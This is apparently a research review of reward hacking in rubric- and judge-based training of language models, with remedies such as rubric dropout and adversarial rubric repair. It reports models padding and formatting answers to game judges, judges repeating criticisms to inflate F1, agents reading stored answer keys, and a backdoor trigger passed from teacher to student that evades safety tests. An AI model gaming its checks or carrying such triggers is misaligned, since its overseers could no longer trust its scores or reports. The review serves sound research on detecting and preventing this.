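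Training a model to imitate the best of six answers, as scored by rubrics, raised appropriateness to 66.3. This suggests that rubrics can help select good answers even when training directly on their summed scores does harm. The model also matched ProRubric's on HealthBench, but its accuracy on a difficult science test fell by 5 points.

The effect of training on summed criteria also depends on the subject. On a broader measure of appropriateness, it lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers can't fully explain the increase.

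### Other ways to protect a rubric

Researchers have also tried varying which criteria count, repairing the rubric before training, and replacing judges with checkers. They used different measures, so the sizes of the gains in this table aren't directly comparable.

| Remedy | What it changes | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal of criteria | Which criteria count in each update | Up to 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA, late in training |
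| Repair against adversarial answers | What the rubric asks for | Rubrics identify the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the next best method |
| Checkers where possible | How the software verifies a criterion | False credit for adversarial answers falls from 21.2% to 18.0% |

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria before each update. A model might learn to start every answer with a bulleted summary because that satisfies "well organised" on any prompt. If that criterion counts only some of the time, the habit earns reward less reliably. The method scores all attempts in a group on the same remaining criteria, so that one can't beat another just by getting easier ones.

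Dropout, which removed half the criteria each time, slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Qwen3-8B's ResearchQA score peaked at 67.5% without dropout and then fell 21.5 points by update 600, while with dropout it peaked at 69.8% and fell 16.4 points. Stopping training at the peak would have preserved more of the score than dropout did. Finding the peak requires some outside signal, though, and the reference judge in this experiment cost 20 times as much as the training judge. The probability gap that Mahmoud and colleagues measured might be a cheaper signal.

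In medical training with Qwen3-8B, removing 20% to 50% of the criteria worked as well as or better than ordinary training, while removing 60% did slightly worse. Removing similar criteria together helped further. If two criteria are nearly the same, removing each independently at a 50% rate eliminates both only a quarter of the time, while removing them together does so half the time.

Giving more weight to the criteria on which attempts differed most led to a lower score on HealthBench-Hard (27.0%) than leaving the rubric unchanged (28.2%). Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra weight puts more pressure on the criteria that the model is already learning to game.

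Dropout can't add a missing requirement or correct a bad one. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a seriously flawed rubric written by a model. One question required an exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the supplied documents gave no such probability and reported no trials on preventing infection. The rubric gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation that the evidence gave no figure scored 36.

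Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric-writing models on 150 questions that the evidence couldn't answer. Under the models' rubrics, a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one on 8% to 26% of questions, depending on the model. The questions were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary requests.

RubricArmor, the method in Yang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor*, looks for such weaknesses before training. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another confirms that the answer has a serious flaw. A third revises the rubric so that the answer loses points. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. Writing actual answers improved the rubrics much more than only listing possible flaws. Accuracy at identifying better answers was 70.1% for rubrics written in one go, 71.7% when a model only listed flaws, and 77.1% with the full method.

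The researchers then trained three policies on 2,000 real user requests. Rubrics from RubricArmor produced the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, usually by a small margin. They also produced the best result on every measure that corrects for length or style, which is indirect evidence that the gains didn't come only from longer or more heavily formatted answers. The experiment didn't measure how often the policies gamed their rubrics.

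In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) check answers to questions about images against individual criteria. If a criterion asks for the time on a clock, a language model extracts the time from the answer and a program compares it with the correct time. The language model can't see the correct time, which it might otherwise copy. For criteria that need a judge, the judge can't see the image, since it might solve the problem itself and then credit an answer that never states the result.

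The checkers also reduced false credit for responses without a final answer, from 15.1% to 11.5%. But adversarial answers still got false credit 18.0% of the time, because a checker can't correct a value the model extracted wrongly. When the model could see the correct values, this rate was 22.4%.

Like Bai and colleagues, Yu and colleagues give no reward to an answer that clearly fails an essential criterion. Across three sets of training data, their full method averaged 77.7% to 78.2% on 15 image tests, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for a pass-or-fail reward. Programs could check about 61% of the criteria in the data used to train and test their judge. Programs could probably check a much smaller share for medical advice, where many criteria concern explanations rather than single values.

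### The reference judges are models too

All the reference judges and panels in these studies are language models, so some apparent gaming may be disagreement between models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked theirs against about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each subject. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, and the strong training judge scored almost the same, at 80.2 and 80.1. So the panel may sometimes have been wrong when it rejected criteria that the strong judge had credited. The weak judge scored only 76.3 and 74.5, which makes the evidence of gaming in its runs more convincing.

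Yang and colleagues argue in *Rubric Dropout* that a constant bias can't make the reference score fall while the training score rises. This is true, but a bias can also grow during training. If the reference judge penalizes long answers more than the training judge does, their scores will move apart as answers get longer, even if the answers stay equally accurate.

Reference judges can also reach opposite conclusions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models, neither shown a rubric, compared a model's science answers from before and after rubric training. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model's answers in 1.2% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 90.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have rewarded the trained model's completeness more than it penalized the extra length.

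Qin and colleagues measured how much the final check for dishonest answers affects their results. They kept the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, and changed only the setup of the model that made this check. Depending on the setup, 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7% of the rubrics counted as exploited.

Human graders wouldn't remove all of this uncertainty. On HealthBench's physician-agreed criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with individual physicians' verdicts was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, and the average physician's was 0.65.

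## How written feedback can be gamed

A model trained by self-distillation has no score to inflate, but it can still drift towards whatever its feedback favours, whether or not that improves its answers. Suppose the program that averages school marks crashes on an empty class, but a code comment claims that it handles every case. A judge accepts the comment as true and writes "handles empty classes well". Given this feedback, the self-teacher assigns such claims a higher probability, and training moves the policy towards making them without fixing the crash.

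Distillation also contains a hidden score. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, point out that the reverse KL can be rewritten as

$$-\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \sum_v \pi(v)\log q(v) + H(\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $q$ the teacher and $H(\pi)$ the entropy of the policy's choices. Moving the policy towards the teacher therefore means maximising the log-probability that the teacher gives to the policy's own words, plus a bonus for variety. The teacher acts as a reward model, and text can do well under it just by being easy to predict.

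Errors can enter at three points. The judge may write a false critique. The teacher that reads the critique may give high probabilities to bad text even when the critique is right. And if developers use critiques to train a reward model, the policy is again maximising a score and can exploit that model as it could any other reward model.

### Judges that share the writer's mistakes

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes feedback going wrong without any change to a model's weights. One copy of a model, the judge, graded a college application essay and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. The loop ran for five rounds on each of 23 essays. The judge scored each version from 1 to 10 using a rubric that covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Human graders with a background in the humanities then scored every version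 with the same rubric, without seeing the earlier versions.

When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the essays, its scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. GPT-4 also scored its own essays too highly, but the human scores were rising again by the end.

When GPT-3.5 graded these essays one at a time, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation appeared when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was worse with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. In one of those conditions the judge saw more rounds than the author did, so knowing about the revisions can't explain the inflation by itself. Pan and colleagues suspect that two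 copies of a model reading the same text misread the rubric in the same way.

Quality can fall without gaming. In *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, every model wrote worse answers when it revised them using only its own feedback, but that feedback may just have been poor. The essay experiment is much better evidence of gaming, because the judge's approval rose while the human scores stalled or fell.

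Unlike a misleading comment on one essay, a bad instruction in a stored prompt affects every later task. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a system in commercial use that rewrote its prompts to satisfy a judge. One new prompt raised the share of explanations that the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Developers can read a prompt, so they are more likely to notice copied phrases there than the same habit in a model's weights. But a small change in wording can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee.

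The production report behind this example, Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), lists eleven ways the feedback failed. Rewriting the judge's rubric soon stopped helping, and the only change that reliably helped was requiring the parts of the judge's output to follow a fixed order. Wahi recommends automatic checks that the judge can't overrule.

Such checks need protection too, since some agents in Wahi's report got perfect scores by reading stored answer keys. Feedback from running code can also mislead, as Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found in a study included in *SpecBench*. Their agents repeatedly revised programs using measurements of how well the programs ran. In 73.8% of runs on code for graphics processors and 46.8% of runs on algorithm problems, the measurement improved but performance on the real task didn't.

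### Judges trained to write better critiques

When the model in training is itself a judge, it can game whatever measures the quality of its critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two cases of this at Alibaba.

In one study, judges were trained to pick the better of two answers. A judge can get half of these choices right by guessing, so a right choice is weak evidence that its reasoning was sound. For example, a judge comparing two answers about the causes of the French Revolution picked the better one for its structure and called both factually correct, although a human reviewer had found historical errors in the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and one judge with 7 billion parameters did so in 44%.

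Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for making the same points as a human critique. Recall is the share of the human's points that the judge also makes. Precision is the share of the judge's points that the human made. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

When the judge was first rewarded for recall, it learned to list an excessive number of criticisms. Recall allows this because an extra criticism can match a point in the human critique but can never lower the score. The training reward rose while the judge's choices on other tests got worse.

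F1 removes that loophole because every unmatched point lowers precision. In longer training, though, the judge began to repeat the same criticism. Repetition can raise the F1 score if the model that compares the critiques counts each repeat as a separate point. In an invented example, the human critique makes two points.

| The judge's critique | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matching point and one wrong point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
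| Both matching points among twenty | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| One matching point written nine times, and one wrong point | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.64 |

The judge earned the extra reward only if its critique's F1 was above 0.5. The critique in the first row falls just short of that threshold, and the one in the last row passes it without adding anything new. The runs with repetition also used a second model to predict the reward for examples without a human critique, so that model may have rewarded the repeats too.

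Wang and colleagues fixed this simply by instructing the model that compared the critiques to check for repeated arguments first. A 7-billion-weight judge trained with the reward for critiques averaged 63.4% on seven tests of its choices, compared with 61.6% without that reward. (The paper gives the first figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match its individual results.) Policies trained with the new judge gave shorter answers, and they won 52% of comparisons against policies trained with the old one and lost 39%.

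Before training, recall had looked better than F1. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared all the points in each pair of critiques, recall matched the researchers' verdicts on 94% of 49 critiques, and F1 matched them on 86%. So a measure that is accurate on ordinary critiques can still fail once a model is trained to score higher on it.

### Teachers that favour text they rarely write

Cui and colleagues studied how the teacher can fail. They used a separate, fixed teacher and no written feedback, so a bad critique can't explain their results. They calculated each token's advantage as in SDPO, but with this teacher in place of the self-teacher.

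In one pairing, a teacher with 1.5 billion weights raised the score of a student of the same size from 20.9% to 37.1% on three years of AIME problems, with no severe repetition. In another, Qwen3-4B taught the untuned model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and training collapsed.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the length limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
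| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The usual warning signs were missing. The loss fell as smoothly as in the successful run, and accuracy even rose a little.

To find the cause, the researchers sorted the answers the student had written before training into ten groups by the teacher's average advantage. For the successful pair, answers in the higher groups were shorter and more often correct, while for the other pair they were longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct. One answer in that pair's top group, to a problem about a woman's morning walk, repeated "T 10" more than 2,000 times. The teacher almost never writes such text itself, so a model that writes well can still be a poor judge of another model's writing.

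A likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict. After "T 10" has appeared a hundred times, both models assign a probability near 100% to another copy, so the advantage of each further copy is close to 0. In ordinary reasoning, the teacher often assigns the student's words a lower probability than the student did. If the student gave a word a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 30%, the advantage is log(0.3/0.5), or about −0.5. A long run of zeros therefore ranks above a real attempt at the problem, and training makes the ordinary text less likely while barely changing the probability of the loop.

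The same arithmetic applies to a self-teacher, although a self-teacher starts much closer to its policy than Qwen3-4B was to this student. A correct critique in the self-teacher's input might not help, because once a loop starts, the recent text largely determines the next word.

Cui and colleagues tried two fixes that kept the teacher. In the first, they ignored answers that reached the length limit. In the second, they started with a student that had already learned from worked examples and rarely wrote repetitive answers. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions.

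| Teacher | No repair | Ignoring cut-off answers | Better starting student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.2% | 13.2% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 10.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.5% | 13.1% | not tested |

Larger teachers didn't prevent the problem. Ignoring cut-off answers stopped the collapse with Qwen3-4B, even though only about a tenth of the answers still contributed to training. But this rule would probably have missed another answer in the top group, which repeated a meaningless string more than 2,000 times and stopped before the length limit. Starting with a better student prevented the collapse, but part of that student's higher accuracy comes from its greater initial ability.

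Both repairs work by changing which of the student's answers the teacher can reinforce. This fits the paper's finding that distillation mostly changed how often the student's existing behaviours appeared. In the two successful pairings, Cui and colleagues found no AIME problem that only the trained student could solve, after giving the original student up to 1,024 tries at the doubtful ones. They didn't give the trained student the same extra tries, so the comparison can't show which could solve more problems.

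Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) had named this danger in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. In their experiments, one model stood for the truth, a teacher learned from it imperfectly, and a student learned from the teacher. Teacher hacking, in which the student fits the teacher's errors at the expense of the truth, occurred when training reused a fixed set of texts. Generating new texts during training reduced it, and their diversity mattered most. Cui and colleagues' student wrote new answers in every round and still collapsed, so new text isn't enough if it includes loops that the teacher ranks highly.

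A student can also copy faults that nobody is looking for. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which a hidden trigger makes the teacher behave harmfully, and the training prompts contain that trigger. The student learns the same response to the trigger while getting better at refusing ordinary harmful requests, so a safety test without the trigger would show an improvement.

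### Smaller gains in training, larger gains elsewhere

Some evidence suggests that written feedback leads to less gaming than scores do. When Qwen3-8B served as its own coach or judge, the general advice used in Experiential Learning led to smaller gains than GRPO on a sample of 1,000 training prompts, but larger gains on new requests.

Ye and colleagues read this as a sign of reward hacking under GRPO. They argue that a score contains little information, so the policy can drift towards any pattern that raises it. Training a policy to imitate a teacher gives it no incentive to take a pattern further than the teacher does.

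Overfitting would explain the pattern at least as well. Each training prompt had its own rubric, and the policy practised on each prompt three times, so it could learn which points to make for that prompt. GPT-4o graded the answers in this comparison, while Qwen3-8B scored them during training. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit Qwen3-8B's errors, GPT-4o should not have rated its answers to the training prompts so highly, unless the two judges make the same errors. Many of the hacks in rubric training were general habits, such as padding, which raise scores on new prompts too. A better test of hacking would compare the training judge's scores with an independent judge's as training proceeds.

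Another of their experiments partly supports the claim that a teacher limits drift. When Ye and colleagues replaced the frozen teacher with the latest policy after each pass through the data, the grade on new requests rose from 80.0 to 80.7, but accuracy on the instruction test IFEval fell from 83.1% to 74.9%. Mixing in general requests, for which the original model was the teacher, raised IFEval accuracy to 79.9%. Accuracy with GRPO was 81.3%, so imitation protects other abilities better than GRPO only when the teacher stays frozen.

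Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not correct for a biased coach. If the coach is biased toward flattery, its advice will encourage flattery, and the policy will learn to flatter.

### Reward models trained on critiques

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used critiques to build a better reward model. They wanted to train on tasks where only a few experts can judge the work and their time is scarce. The policy still maximised a score, so this experiment tests whether critiques make a score harder to exploit.

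In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, was the expert and critiqued a story in detail before scoring it from 0 to 100. Another copy of Qwen3-8B was the reward model. In the other setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment research, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert.

The fine-tuning method has four steps:

1. The expert critiques and scores a batch of the policy's work.
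2. The reward model learns to produce the same critiques and scores.
3. The policy trains against the reward model for a few hundred updates.
4. The expert reviews the policy's latest work, the reward model learns from these reviews, and the policy continues training.

Ye and Benton compared each method with a policy trained directly on the expert's scores. That policy gained 39 points on stories and 18 on research plans. The table shows what share of that gain each method recovered and how many fewer pieces of work the expert had to review.

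| Source of the reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Reward model with a rubric based on critiques | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Reward model fine-tuned on less feedback | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Reward model fine-tuned on more feedback | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

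Fine-tuning worked much better than putting the expert's guidance into a prompt. On research plans, the rubric did no better than the reward model alone. Rubrics also stopped helping after the first round of stories. Ye and Benton interpret this to mean that once a policy has trained against a judge, changes to the judge's prompt can no longer correct it.

Another reward model for stories, trained to test the value of the written critiques, used only the expert's scores and as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. In every round, the expert's opinion of the stories began to fall within 200 updates. New scores corrected the reward model, but the policy soon exploited it again. The reward model trained on full critiques remained useful for rounds of 800 updates.

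They also ran the reverse experiment, giving the reward model the expert's critiques without the scores. The model read each critique, wrote its own assessment, and learned to produce that assessment without the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gain, as much as training on the same amount of data with both critiques and scores, so the scores added little to the critiques.

The comparison between critiques and scores is confounded because the reward model trained on critiques wrote out its reasoning before grading each story, while the one trained on scores produced a number directly. Some of the difference may come from this reasoning instead of from training on the expert's critiques. Reasoning alone isn't enough, since the reward model with no expert feedback also wrote a critique first and recovered only 8%. Testing a reward model that reasons before grading but is trained only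 on the expert's scores would separate the two effects.

Critiques of the policy's recent outputs also seem to matter. When Ye and Benton restarted the policy from the beginning, reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but the first, which was trained only on the original policy's stories, did not. Similarly, the model that predicted rewards for Wang and colleagues' judge lost accuracy during training if they left it fixed, but stayed accurate if they kept updating it on new critiques.

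These results are more direct evidence against gaming than the Experiential Learning comparison, because Ye and Benton tracked the reward model's scores and the expert's scores separately. But the expert was a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, which also measured the final result, so a story that exploited a weakness in it would have counted as a success. Direct training on the expert's scores eventually made the policy's outputs collapse into a narrow range, and the researchers chose by hand where to stop. They also studied only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

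Neither Ye and Benton nor Ye and colleagues tested a policy that tries to mislead its critic. A policy that writes stories has little to hide, because the critic can see everything that matters in the text. A research plan or a medical answer can contain a false claim that the critic can't check, so the critique may leave it uncorrected. Researchers could test how well a policy can mislead its critic by instructing it to conceal known errors, counting how many the critic finds, and checking whether training on the critiques makes concealment more common.
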